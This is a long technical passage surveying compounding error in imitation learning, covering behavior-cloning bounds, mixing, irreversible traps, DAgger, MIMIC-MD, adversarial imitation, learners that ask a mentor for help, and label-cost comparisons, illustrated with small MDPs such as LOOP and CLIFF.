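Similar bounds appear in reinforcement learning, where algorithms that update a policy in small steps must account for how far the states will shift. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, bound the distance between two policies' long-run state distributions by their average disagreement on one policy's states, multiplied by K − 1. K is Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, which is the same from every starting state. For the clone in the two-state model, K − 1 equals 1/(ε + ρ), which is the 1/(1 − κ) of the mixing bound. But their theorem uses the largest K of any policy in the environment, so one slow-mixing policy can make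 the bound very loose, even if nobody would run that policy. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) takes the constant from one of the two chains and averages the disagreement over the other chain's states, as in the table, and proves that no smaller constant of this kind exists. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also replaces Kemeny's constant with a tighter one that is easier to compute.

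Without any assumption of this kind, the quadratic bound is the best available. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) studies tasks without a fixed end, in which a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value. Its bound for behavior cloning grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the paper shows that this growth is unavoidable in an MDP with one starting state and two absorbing states. If the clone's chain contracts, the same steps as above replace one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) with 1 + γ/(1 − γκ). For γ = 0.999 and κ = 0.899, that reduces the factor from 1,000 to 10.8. Zhang and Ross also found that older bounds for discounted rewards become meaningless for the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1, so they turned to Kemeny's constant.

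### A clone can also settle in a trap

Behavior cloning can be unsafe even when the clone's chain mixes. Suppose that the clone falls into a trap with probability ε at every step, as it does in CLIFF, and never leaves. It eventually ends up in the trap from any starting state, so its starting point matters less and less. Its chain approaches a single long-run distribution at an exponential rate, which satisfies Mitrophanov's definition of uniform ergodicity.

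The contraction factor of this chain is 1 − ε, and the mixing bound becomes

Tε(1 + 1/ε) = T(1 + ε),

which is more than the highest cost any episode can have. The bound is true and worthless. For ε = 0.001 the mixing time is 1,386 steps, and what the chain has forgotten by then is mainly the road. The expert in CLIFF, meanwhile, stays on the edge if it starts there and in the trap if it starts there, so its chain does not mix at all. The clone mixes better than the expert only because it falls.

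In CLIFF, using more data to halve ε to 0.0005 leaves the bound at about T, because the clone then takes twice as long to recover from a mistake. With ρ = 0.1, halving ε lowers the bound at T = 1,000 from 10.9 to 5.5. The bound therefore depends on how the clone's recovery time, about 1/(1 − κ) steps, compares with the time between mistakes, about 1/ε steps. If the first is ten steps and the second a thousand, the clone has almost always recovered before its next mistake. When the two are similar, as in CLIFF, mixing gives no useful guarantee.

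The conditions that imitation papers usually state do not determine whether a cloned policy drifts back to familiar states. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023) assumes that the Markov chains of the expert and the clone are both irreducible, meaning that every state can eventually be reached from every other, and aperiodic, meaning that the chain does not run in a fixed cycle. Irreducibility rules out a ditch that the car can never leave, but it allows one that the car leaves with probability one in a million per step, which is practically as bad on a 1,000-step drive. The assumption also fits poorly with a careful driver, because if the expert's chain is irreducible and includes the ditch, the expert must also drive into it from time to time.

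### Environments that bring any policy back

The return probability ρ can come from two places, the environment or the clone's own actions.

Some environments return to familiar states almost regardless of what the policy does. A racing game, for example, might occasionally put the car back in the middle of the track, wherever it is and however the player steers. Suppose that at every step, in any state and after any action, the environment draws the next state from one fixed distribution with probability β. This is called a Doeblin condition. The next-state distributions of any two copies of the chain then overlap by at least β, so κ is at most 1 − β for every policy. The same resets apply to the expert, so its demonstrations also cover the states the clone returns to. Because the bound on κ holds for any clone, the mixing bound can be established before training, and β = 0.1 guarantees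 a gap of at most 11Tε.

In other environments, the policy can return to familiar states only by taking the right action. In LOOP, for example, it must take a2 to return from s2. The next table compares four cases, with ε = 0.001 on the expert's states and T = 1,000.

| Case | Expert's κ | Clone's κ | Clone's mixing bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP, clone always wrong in s2 | 0 | 0.999 | 1,001 | 368 |
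| LOOP, clone guesses at random in s2 | 0 | 0.499 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| LOOP with a 0.1 chance per step of a reset to s1, clone always wrong in s2 | 0 | 0.899 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| CLIFF | 1 | 0.999 | 1,001 | 368 |

The reset reduces the gap from 368 steps to under 9, although the clone has still learned nothing about s2. Random guessing does even better because half of the guesses are right. The expert's κ is 0 in all three versions of LOOP, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

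Published assumptions often blur the distinction between what the environment allows and what the policy does. Zhang and Ross assume for their main theorem that every policy's Markov chain is irreducible and aperiodic. This is a severe restriction on the environment, since no driver could then keep the car in its lane indefinitely. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (2020) assumes that for any two states, some action leads from one to the other in a single step with positive probability. Together with two further assumptions, this makes the chain converge uniformly for every setting of the learner's parameters. But the assumption only requires that such an action exists, so the speed of convergence still depends on how often the learner chooses it.

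Total variation distance is also too strict for continuous positions, because it treats two cars a millimeter apart as entirely different. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) uses a condition under which the effect of a past action error on the car's position shrinks geometrically over time. This is the counterpart of contraction in control theory.

Mixing is also not necessary for a small gap. A clone that takes a wrong exit and stays on an equally good parallel road has a κ of 1, but its learner recoverability is close to zero. A mixing bound depends only on the states, so it can't account for the parallel road being equally good.

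## What happens when a mistake cannot be undone?

An irreversible state, or trap, is one from which no policy can return to the states of successful behavior. In CLIFF, the simplest example, a clone that errs with a fixed probability ε at each step loses about T²ε/2 when Tε is small.

This calculation takes ε as given, so it leaves open whether a better algorithm could use the same demonstrations to make ε so small that the quadratic growth hardly matters. Ross and Bagnell's example does not rule that out, because cloning solves the example after one demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues ruled it out in 2020 with an MDP in which every algorithm loses on the order of |S|T²/n.

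### Rare junctions above a drop

The MDP's |S| states are the drop b, ordinary road, and |S| − 2 rare junctions. Until the car enters b, the environment draws its position afresh at every step, giving each junction a probability of 1/(n + 1) and the ordinary road the rest. In each position, only the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a new draw. Any other action earns 0 and puts the car in b, where it stays and earns nothing until the episode ends. The expert never enters b, so it earns T.

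Rajaraman and colleagues choose the expert's action at random, separately for every position and every step. Knowing the expert's action in one position therefore doesn't help predict its action in another, or in the same position one step later.

The factor |S|/n comes from the chance of reaching a junction that no demonstration covers. A given junction at a given step is missing from all n demonstrations with probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n, which is slightly more than 1/e, or 37%. Summing over the junctions gives the learner a chance of at least (|S| − 2)/(e(n + 1)) per step of reaching an uncovered one. A junction probability of 1/(n + 1) is the worst for the learner, because the demonstrations would cover more common junctions and the learner would seldom reach rarer ones.

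A guess among |A| actions at such a junction is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|. The first factor of T comes from the number of steps at which this can happen, since the chance of meeting an unfamiliar junction in the first half of the episode is on the order of |S|T/n when |S|T/n is small. The second comes from the reward lost, since a wrong guess in the first half of the episode loses at least T/2 steps of reward.

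Suppose there are 100 junctions, two actions and 9,999 demonstrations. Any learner then falls with an average probability of at least 0.0018 per step, so its expected loss is at least 9 steps of reward for T = 100, 33 for T = 200 and 117 for T = 400. A clone that copies the demonstrations and guesses at junctions they don't cover matches these bounds exactly.

The bound also applies to a learner that runs n training episodes and may ask the expert for the right action in every state it visits. If the learner ignores the expert's answer during training, it lands in b and learns nothing more about any junction in that episode. Its best strategy is to follow the expert every time, which produces the same data as n demonstrations, so DAgger can't improve on behavior cloning here. Assuming an optimal expert doesn't help either, because the expert in this MDP already earns the highest possible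 reward.

The construction depends on an expert whose choice at a junction changes from step to step. If the expert always took the same exit at the same junction, each demonstration would give the learner T chances to see it instead of one. The drop would still be permanent, but even with the least favorable junction probabilities, the chance of facing an unfamiliar junction in this MDP would be on the order of |S|/(nT) per step, and the loss would be on the order of |S|T/n.

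### One bad state is enough

In the junction example, errors can occur in many places. Swamy and colleagues show that an error in a single state is enough for error to compound. Their example, UNICYCLE, has two states. In s1 the expert always plays a1, which stays in s1, while a2 leads to s2. Every step in s2 costs 1, and the only action there stays in s2.

If the learner plays a2 in s1 with probability ε, it incurs loss at every step after its first mistake. Its total expected loss is therefore on the order of εT² while εT is small, as in CLIFF. For ε = 0.001, the expected loss is 4.8 at T = 100 and 368 at T = 1,000.

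The learner's mistakes do not lead to more mistakes here, because there is nothing to get wrong in s2. Perfect expert labels for every state the learner reaches would reveal errors only in s1. The loss still grows quadratically because each mistake causes more loss in a longer episode. To keep the loss below 1% of the episode, the learner's error in s1 has to shrink in proportion to the episode length, from about 0.0002 for T = 100 to about 0.00002 for T = 1,000.

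### Detours, deadlines and critical states

Many mistakes fall between a wobble in the lane and a drop. Suppose that a driver who misses an exit has to continue to the next one and come back, which takes k steps. If each of those steps costs 1, then u is about k. A mistake made with fewer than k steps left costs only the steps that remain. With an error probability of ε per step on the road, the expected cost for T greater than k is at most

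ε(kT − k(k − 1)/2),

and for T up to k it is at most εT(T + 1)/2. The same missed exit therefore behaves like a trap on a drive shorter than the detour and like a fixed fine on a much longer one. For k = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 5 at T = 100 and 95 at T = 1,000, compared with 500 if the car could never come back.

Deadlines can make a mistake irreversible even when the car can return to the road, because the driver can't recover the lost time. If the last ferry leaves at a fixed step, a driver who is 20 steps early can take a ten-step detour and still catch it, but a driver who is five steps early will miss it. If every later step on the wrong shore counts as a failure, u is about T for the second driver. The two cases look identical in a state description that leaves out the clock.

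The number of chances to make an irreversible mistake also matters. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, call a state critical if only a few actions there are nearly as good as the best one. For a driver, a gap in the guardrail is a critical state because only a few steering angles work well there, unlike on an open stretch of highway.

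Suppose a fraction c of steps are critical, meaning that a wrong action there loses the rest of the episode, and wrong actions elsewhere are harmless. A clone with error ε then loses about cεT²/2. If longer roads have proportionally more gaps, c is constant and the loss grows quadratically with T. If every road has three evenly spread gaps, c is 3/T and the loss is about 1.5εT, which is linear in T. In both cases a fall is permanent and u is about T.

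Kumar and colleagues find that offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards, can do better than behavior cloning even on expert data when critical states are rare. It can learn from the rewards that many actions are acceptable on the open highway, whereas cloning treats every departure from the expert as equally bad. This advantage requires rewards, which a cloning dataset normally doesn't have.

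### What a simulator adds

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can tell that an exit leads over a drop before taking it. In the junction MDP, that knowledge is enough to solve the task, since only one action in each position avoids b and the demonstrations never enter b. It is realistic to assume the transitions are known when an accurate simulator exists but nobody can write down the reward.

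For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed an algorithm called MIMIC-MD in their 2020 paper, and its expected gap is on the order of |S|T^1.5/n. It works as follows:

1. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half.
2. It uses the known transitions to work out where the expert goes as long as it stays in those states. This is equivalent to simulating an unlimited number of expert episodes, so this part of the calculation has no sampling error.
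3. A simulated episode has to stop when it reaches a state whose expert action is unknown. For these episodes the algorithm uses the second half of the demonstrations to estimate which states the expert visits and which actions it takes.
4. It chooses actions in the unfamiliar states so that its own visits match this estimate as closely as possible at every step.

The benefit comes from having to estimate only a small share of episodes. With n samples, the error in estimating a distribution over |S| states is about √(|S|/n). If the part being estimated has total probability m, the error falls to about √(|S|m/n). The probability that the expert has reached an unfamiliar state by step t is at most about |S|t/n, so the error at step t is about |S|√t/n. Adding this up over T steps gives about |S|T^1.5/n.

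Without the simulated episodes, the learner would have to match the raw frequencies in the demonstrations. Its gap would be on the order of T√(|S|/n), which is linear in T but shrinks slowly as n grows. The table compares the three rates for |S| = 100 and T = 100, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | n = 100,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 10 | 0.1 |
| Matching raw frequencies | 3.2 | 0.32 |
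| MIMIC-MD | 1 | 0.01 |

With ten million demonstrations, the method whose gap is linear in T is the worst of the three.

MIMIC-MD's dependence on T cannot be improved in general. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that with three or more states, any learner can face an MDP in which it loses at least on the order of T^1.5/n with constant probability. In their four-state illustration, a car on a highway reaches a fork with probability 1/n at each step. The expert then turns onto either a road that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or a road that gives no reward, and the car cannot return from either. The expert's choice depends on the step at which it reaches the fork, and for a constant fraction of steps no demonstration shows that choice.

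A perfect map does not help, because both turns are possible and the learner doesn't know which one the expert prefers. Each unseen choice changes the probability of being on the rewarded road by about 1/n at all later steps. The learner's guesses are too high at some steps and too low at others, so the errors partly cancel and add up to about √t/n after t steps. But in the junction MDP, every wrong guess loses reward and no other guess can make up for it, so the total grows like t/n.

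The expert in the four-state example isn't optimal, because it sometimes takes the road with no reward. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, an algorithm in the 2021 paper reduces the gap in that MDP to about T/n, up to a logarithmic factor. In the simplest version, with reward only on the last step, the learner counts how often the expert turned onto the rewarded road in the demonstrations and turns that way with the same frequency at every step. On average, its chance of ending up there is within about 1/n of the expert's, however long the episode is.

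Rajaraman and colleagues extended this result to any single state in any MDP with known transitions, but the policy differs for each target state. They left open whether one policy can match all states at once. Such a policy would have a gap on the order of |S|T/n, which would eliminate compounding error when transitions are known.

### Matching rewards on the learner's own rollouts

A learner that has no simulator but can practice in the environment can compare its own episodes with the expert's. In adversarial imitation, a second model, the discriminator, searches for differences between the two sets of episodes, and the learner changes its policy to reduce them. Swamy and colleagues describe a large family of these algorithms as reward matching. The discriminator picks the reward function in some class that maximizes the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's. If that difference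 is at most ε and the true reward is in the class, the imitation gap over T steps is at most Tε.

This holds in every MDP, including CLIFF, and does not require an expert who answers questions. But the ε in this bound is a different quantity from the error rate in the T²ε bound. Suppose a clone falls off the edge on the first step with probability p and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its expected loss is pT. The two analyses account for that loss as follows.

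| | T = 100, p = 0.1 | T = 1,000, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average classification error on the expert's states (p/T) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Average reward difference per step (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Imitation gap | 10 | 100 |

The gap is T² times the first row and T times the second. The policy and the loss are the same in both cases. The reward difference is larger because it includes every step the clone spends at the bottom, so it already contains one factor of T.

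A linear bound therefore helps only if the learner can keep the reward difference small as T grows. When u is about T, this may require a classification error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as in UNICYCLE. Swamy and colleagues note that this can be difficult in practice. Xu and colleagues' result for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an algorithm of this type, has a similar condition. If GAIL optimizes its objective well, their bound on its gap grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the bound for cloning grows quadratically. They do not claim that GAIL is better overall.

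Practice does let the learner see the consequences of its actions, which is very useful in some environments with an especially harsh trap. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies one such class of MDPs, called Reset Cliff. Its states are either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a good state, which can be any of them. All other actions earn nothing and lead to the bad states, which the learner can never leave. The junction MDP belongs to this class.

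On this class of MDPs, a form of adversarial imitation that matches the learner's visits to the expert's at every step has a proven gap on the order of √(|S|/n), and never more than 1, however large T is. The analysis assumes that the algorithm can compute its own visits exactly. A wrong action in the middle of the episode puts the learner in states the expert never visits, which spoils the match at every later step. The best match therefore takes the expert's action even in states that no demonstration covers. The learner can still choose wrongly at the last step, because no later steps are affected. At earlier steps, the same severe penalty that ruins a clone lets the matching algorithm identify the right action.

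Practice can also take many attempts, because the learner has to find a good policy by trial and error. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which each of |A| actions leads to a different branch at every step. With three actions and T = 20, the tree has about 3.5 billion paths, but a learner that could train at demonstrated states on every level would face only 60 separate choices.

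### Restarting from demonstrated states

Demonstrations contain such states. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) start training episodes from states the expert visited, so the learner doesn't have to reach them by itself. One version trains a separate policy for each step, beginning with the last. To train the policy for step 40, it puts the learner in a state the expert reached at step 40, has the learner take a random action, and lets the policies already trained for the later steps finish the episode. A second version trains a single policy and picks the starting step at random.

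In the worst case, standard methods need on the order of |A|^T interactions to get within half of the best possible reward. With restarts, the number needed for each round of training grows only as T³.

The drawback is a worst-case gap that is again on the order of εT², where ε is the training error, and the 2023 paper proves that this bound is tight. In training, every episode starts from a state the expert reached, but in use the learner starts at the beginning and has to get to each state on its own. One early mistake can take it to a state where it never trained.

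Restarting still has an advantage over cloning, because the learner finds out how its own later policies behave. In an example called DANTE, there are three rows and the aim is to stay in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down with some probability and all later policies go straight. A learner trained by cloning copies the expert at step 1 and stays in the middle, so it may drop to the bottom row at step 2 and stay there for the rest of the episode. A learner trained with restarts discovers this risk in its practice episodes and moves up at step 1. If it then moves down at step 2, it only returns to the middle row and loses nothing compared with the expert.

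Learner recoverability is a property of the clone, and training with restarts can improve it where the environment offers a safer route. CLIFF has no upper row to move to, so restarts cannot reduce the damage from a fall.

Swamy and colleagues also mix the two kinds of training episode to get some of the benefits of both, starting from a demonstrated state with probability α. They call this FILTER, and its gap is at most the smaller of the two bounds. In their experiments, each method had 25 demonstrations. That was enough for plain cloning to match the expert on the simulated walking tasks, so they made those tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than standard reward matching in four of five environments. Mixing the two kinds of start worked better on the walking tasks, and always starting from demonstrated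 states worked better in mazes, where the route is hard to find.

These results mainly concern training speed, and the experiments did not vary T to measure compounding. The method also requires placing the learner in any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but on a real road the researcher would have to drive the car back to each demonstrated position, which is impossible if the car has fallen into a ravine.

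### Asking before acting

In the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner can query the expert during training but must act alone afterwards. If the clone can also query the expert during the task, it can ask which exit to take at an unfamiliar junction, so it never falls. The expected number of queries per episode is at most 4|S|T/(9n), so it grows only linearly with T, even though u is still T. In the example with 100 junctions and 9,999 demonstrations, the clone would make about 0.4 queries in a 100-step episode and 1.5 in a 400-step episode, instead of losing 9 and 117 steps of reward.

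A clone with a finite list of states can check whether it has seen the current one. Most learners have no such list and need another way to decide when to ask the expert. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one for an environment that never restarts. The learner keeps a set of candidate models of the expert and considers only those that have predicted the expert well so far. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability.

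For example, suppose one candidate predicts that the driver goes straight with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the other predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The learner goes straight with probability 0.6, goes left with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. It asks less often when the candidates agree more.

If the true model of the expert is among the leading candidates, the learner never chooses an action on its own more often than the expert would. It therefore will not drive off a cliff that the expert always avoids. When the learner asks the expert with probability θ, each action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the expert. Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rare over time and that events unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the learner. Their main assumption is that the initial candidates include the true model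 of the expert, which must also not drop out of the leading set by bad luck.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when a learner can avoid disaster by asking only a few questions. Each round has some chance of a catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the probability of avoiding one in every round. It can ask a mentor for the right action and apply the answers to similar situations. They prove that in general, an algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable by the usual standards of online learning, both the rate of questions and the shortfall compared with the mentor approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

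*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) extends this to MDPs. Under similar assumptions, its algorithm works in any MDP, including those with traps and without restarts. Both the total reward it loses relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than T. This is consistent with the |S|T²/n lower bound, because the learner in that bound has to guess in unfamiliar states and cannot ask for help.

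The assumption about similar situations is hardest to satisfy near a trap. It requires that the mentor's action in one state be nearly as good in a nearby state, with a loss proportional to the distance. Half a meter from the edge of a drop, the right steering angle may be quite different from the one at two meters, so the constant of proportionality is large and the learner has to ask the mentor about closely spaced positions. The mentor also has to answer before the car moves on, which at five steering decisions a second gives a human driver a fifth of a second. A real car would therefore need to slow down or stop first, and stopping must also be safe.

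## If the expert could recover, will a policy cloned from its demonstrations recover too?

The cloned policy won't necessarily recover. The expert in LOOP corrects any mistake in one step, but its demonstrations never include s2, where the correction is needed. More demonstrations would only add records of a1 in s1, so what the clone does in s2 depends on how its learning algorithm extrapolates.

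Spencer and colleagues compare cloning, DAgger and FAIL on three small MDPs that differ in how easily the expert recovers. FAIL trains the learner to reach the same states as the expert without asking for labels. The table gives the order of the worst-case gap when the policy class does not contain the expert, so ε cannot fall to zero.

| How the expert recovers | Behavior cloning | FAIL | DAgger |
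|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | T²ε | Tε | Tε |
| In k steps | T²ε | T²ε | kTε |
| Never | T²ε | T²ε | T²ε |

The expert's ability to recover makes no difference to the cloning column.

### How much interaction can save

The table holds ε fixed, and the comparison could change if we fix the number of demonstrations instead. LOOP then becomes easy, because a clone can learn from one demonstration that a1 is right in s1, and it then never leaves s1. To find out whether demonstrations can be insufficient even with their number fixed, we need an MDP in which some first mistakes are unavoidable.

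Rajaraman and colleagues provided one in their 2021 paper on the value of interaction, along with two bounds for MDPs with |S| states. A learner that runs n episodes of its own and can ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches can reduce its gap to the order of u|S|T/n, and no learner can do better except by logarithmic factors. For any learner that has n demonstrations and no interaction, there is an MDP with u = 1 in which the gap is at least of the order of |S|T²/n, up to a maximum of about T.

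The ratio between the two bounds is T/u. On a 3,000-step drive with u = 3, interaction could reduce the worst-case gap by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants. Where u is close to T, as in CLIFF, interaction offers no such reduction.

The MDP that is hard to learn from demonstrations is the one with rare junctions above a drop, except that one action in b now brings the car back to the road. If that action earns a reward of 1, as the expert's action does everywhere else, a wrong turn loses one step of reward when the expert takes over, so u = 1. But the expert never enters b, so a learner with only demonstrations has to search for the action that leads out. The theorem requires at least T actions, so even a clone that tries a different action at every step is still in b after T/2 steps at least half the time.

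The table gives the expected steps of reward lost in the earlier example of 100 junctions and 9,999 demonstrations, now with 400 actions. At each step, the car has probability 0.0037 of reaching a junction that no demonstration covers, and a guess there is almost always wrong.

| Horizon T | No way out of b | Clone guesses at random in b | Learner knows the way out of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 15 | 0.4 |
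| 200 | 59 | 51 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 191 | 150 | 1.5 |

A drop that the expert can climb out of is almost as bad for the clone as one that nobody can. If the way out is the same at every step, a single expert label in b moves the learner from the middle column to the right-hand one. The clone's loss also depends heavily on the number of actions. With ten, random guessing finds the way out in about ten steps, and the loss at T = 400 falls from 150 to about 13.

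The interactive learner reaches its bound by using mirror descent to change its action probabilities a little after each labelled episode. A simpler learner, which stores every label and guesses where it has none, shows where the rate comes from. Because the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, this learner makes at most one mistake per state and step, so at most |S|T mistakes over all n episodes. Its final policy is one of the n policies it used in training, picked at random and followed for a whole episode.

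Each of those policies depends only on the episodes before it, so its mistakes in its own training episode are a fair sample of the mistakes it would make in a new one. The randomly chosen policy therefore makes at most |S|T/n mistakes per episode on average, and each widens the gap to the expert's performance by at most u. This counting argument does not work for a clone, because the demonstrations never show the expert's action at b, however often the clone ends up there.

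To prove that no interactive learner can do better, Rajaraman and colleagues reuse the original junction MDP, where the drop is permanent, and multiply every reward by u/T. The total reward in an episode is then at most u, so a fall can lose no more than u, and the old lower bound of |S|T²/n becomes u|S|T/n. This version of the bound requires n to be at least |S|T. In this MDP, u is small because the rewards were scaled down, not because the expert can recover from the drop.

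These results assume a finite number of states and a separate policy for each step, so data from one step doesn't help the learner at another. Cloning can do better when the expert follows the same rule at every step, as the next section explains.

### What DAgger does

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) does not need a finite list of states, and it trains a single policy for all steps. In its simplest form, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues works as follows:

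1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm stores each state with the expert's action, as in behavior cloning.
2. A supervised learning algorithm trains a policy on all the data stored so far.
3. The new policy performs the task, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The labels don't affect what happens in the episode.
4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the old data and goes back to step 2.
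5. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data.

In a variant, the expert takes some of the actions in step 3, with a probability that falls each round. Early policies make many mistakes and can spend most of an episode in states that later policies never reach.

In the bound uTε, DAgger makes ε small on the learner's own states but does not ensure a small u. In each round, the current policy is tested on states that it reached itself and has not yet trained on, so if it agrees with the expert there, its error on its own states is low. Training on the pooled data makes the average error over all rounds approach ε_N, the error of the best single policy for the pooled data. Ross and colleagues prove that after about T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one policy has an error on its own states of at most ε_N plus a term of order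 1/T. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, or another training method with the same guarantee on average error.

The environment, the expert and the cost determine the other factor, u, which DAgger cannot change. In LOOP with T = 100, if the learner ends up with an error of 0.001 in both s1 and s2, it loses about 0.1 steps per episode, compared with 4.9 for the clone. In CLIFF, DAgger adds labels for s_x, where actions make no difference, and a learner with an error of 0.001 at the edge still loses 4.9 steps. A large u also lengthens training, because DAgger needs on the order of uT rounds to keep the total gap within a constant of uTε_N.

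DAgger also can't reduce ε below the lowest error the policy class allows. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* writes the bound as uT times the sum of two terms, the average error of the best policy in the class on the states seen in training and a term that shrinks as the learner adapts to its labels. If the class contains only linear controllers and none can copy a driver's steering near the edge of the road, more labels reduce only the second term.

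### Two games, two kinds of mistake

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games in which mistakes have different consequences. In the kart-racing game, the kart drove at a fixed speed while the controller set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each training round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track. SMILe, an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell that randomly mixes the policies from all its rounds, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

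When the kart falls, the game puts it back in the middle of the track, so it returns to familiar states even if the controller has learned nothing about recovery. DAgger corrected mistakes made before the fall, when the kart had drifted toward the edge but a driver could still have steered back. Because the game resets the kart after every fall, a clone's total number of falls should grow roughly in proportion to the number of laps, so the experiment does not test for quadratic growth.

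Super Mario Bros. has no such reset. Running into an enemy or falling into a gap can end the attempt, which lasts at most 60 seconds. Getting stuck against an obstacle is a milder mistake, because the player can still jump over it. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the exact consequences of future actions. The learner consisted of four linear classifiers, one for each button (left, right, jump and speed), and saw only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Ross and colleagues used randomly generated easy stages and measured how far Mario got on average, out of about 4,200 to 4,300 units. Each method ran for 20 rounds with 5,000 labelled examples per round.

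The clone often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations didn't show what to do right next to one. As in LOOP, a single action would have freed the clone. More demonstrations did not help. The iterative methods reached those positions in training, received the expert's labels for them, and eventually learned to get out.

In its simplest form, DAgger got Mario an average of 2,980 units through a stage. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest form collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place, whereas the expert's occasional actions freed him and produced more varied data. Even 3,030 units is only about 70% of the average stage. Average distance doesn't separate deaths from running out of time,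 so it is unclear how much of the remaining shortfall came from mistakes that were impossible to recover from.

In the handwriting task, mistakes have little effect on later predictions, because only 26 of the classifier's 154 inputs record its guess for the previous letter. The other 128 are the current letter's pixels, which don't depend on its earlier guesses. Accuracy was 82% for a classifier that ignored the previous letter, 83.6% for one trained on correct previous letters, and 85.5% for one trained with DAgger.

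### When a label costs more than a demonstration

Rajaraman and colleagues compare n demonstrations with n labelled episodes, as if both took the expert the same effort. A human driver may find it much easier to drive for ten minutes than to label 3,000 images. Foster and colleagues found that, when we count annotated episodes, no interactive algorithm can improve on cloning in general if the policy class contains the expert. Their worst case allows u to be as large as R, the total payoff of an episode, so interaction can still help when u is small.

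Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead of episodes. A demonstration of T steps costs T units, and one interactive label costs C units, where C is at least 1. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for only one label per episode. It runs the current policy, picks one of the states it visited at random, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next episode. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π, the gap after N labels is, with high probability, at most of the order of

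uT log|Π|/N.

For the same cost, cloning gets CN/T demonstrations, and its gap is at most of the order of RT log|Π|/(CN). STAGGER's bound is therefore better when C is well below R/u. In LOOP with T = 100 and u = 1, R/u is 100, so labels could cost many times more than demonstrated steps and still be worth it. On the ten-minute drive with u = 3, R/u is 1,000. In CLIFF, R/u is 1 and C is at least 1, so STAGGER's bound is never better.

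The STAGGER bound agrees with the separation theorem. If the policy can differ at each step, there are |A|^(|S|T) candidate policies, so log|Π| is |S|T log|A|. With T labels in each of n episodes, the total number of labels N is nT. The STAGGER bound then becomes u|S|T log|A|/n, which matches the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues up to a factor of log|A|.

Asking for one label per episode makes better use of each label. If the expert labels a whole episode at once, all T labels are for states visited by the same policy, and the learner cannot use the first label before collecting the rest. Li and Zhang point out that this delay can increase the number of labels needed by a factor of T. However, with one label per episode, a thousand labels require a thousand episodes, and their analysis does not penalize the number of episodes. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real road it would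 mean a thousand drives with an unfinished policy and a passenger ready to take over.

Li and Zhang also compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated robots that learn to walk or run, with T = 1,000 and a neural network as the expert. When STAGGER received as many labels as cloning had demonstrated steps, it did better than cloning and was more stable. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning even with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. The robots have continuous actions, whereas the theorem covers discrete ones, a gap Li and Zhang acknowledge.

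### Demonstrations first, labels afterwards

Starting with labels alone can also be wasteful, because an untrained policy may fail long before it reaches a state where a label would help. Li and Zhang call this the cold-start problem and built an MDP that combines it with the problem of LOOP.

The expert normally walks along the edge of a cliff, and the edge consists of many states. Any wrong action there leads over the edge to b, a state nobody can leave. With a small probability β, the expert's action instead leads to a safe slope, from which the right action leads back to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, b′. The expert could leave b′ with one action, but a learner that doesn't know this action usually stays there for the rest of the episode. Each state has more than 10T actions, so guessing rarely works.

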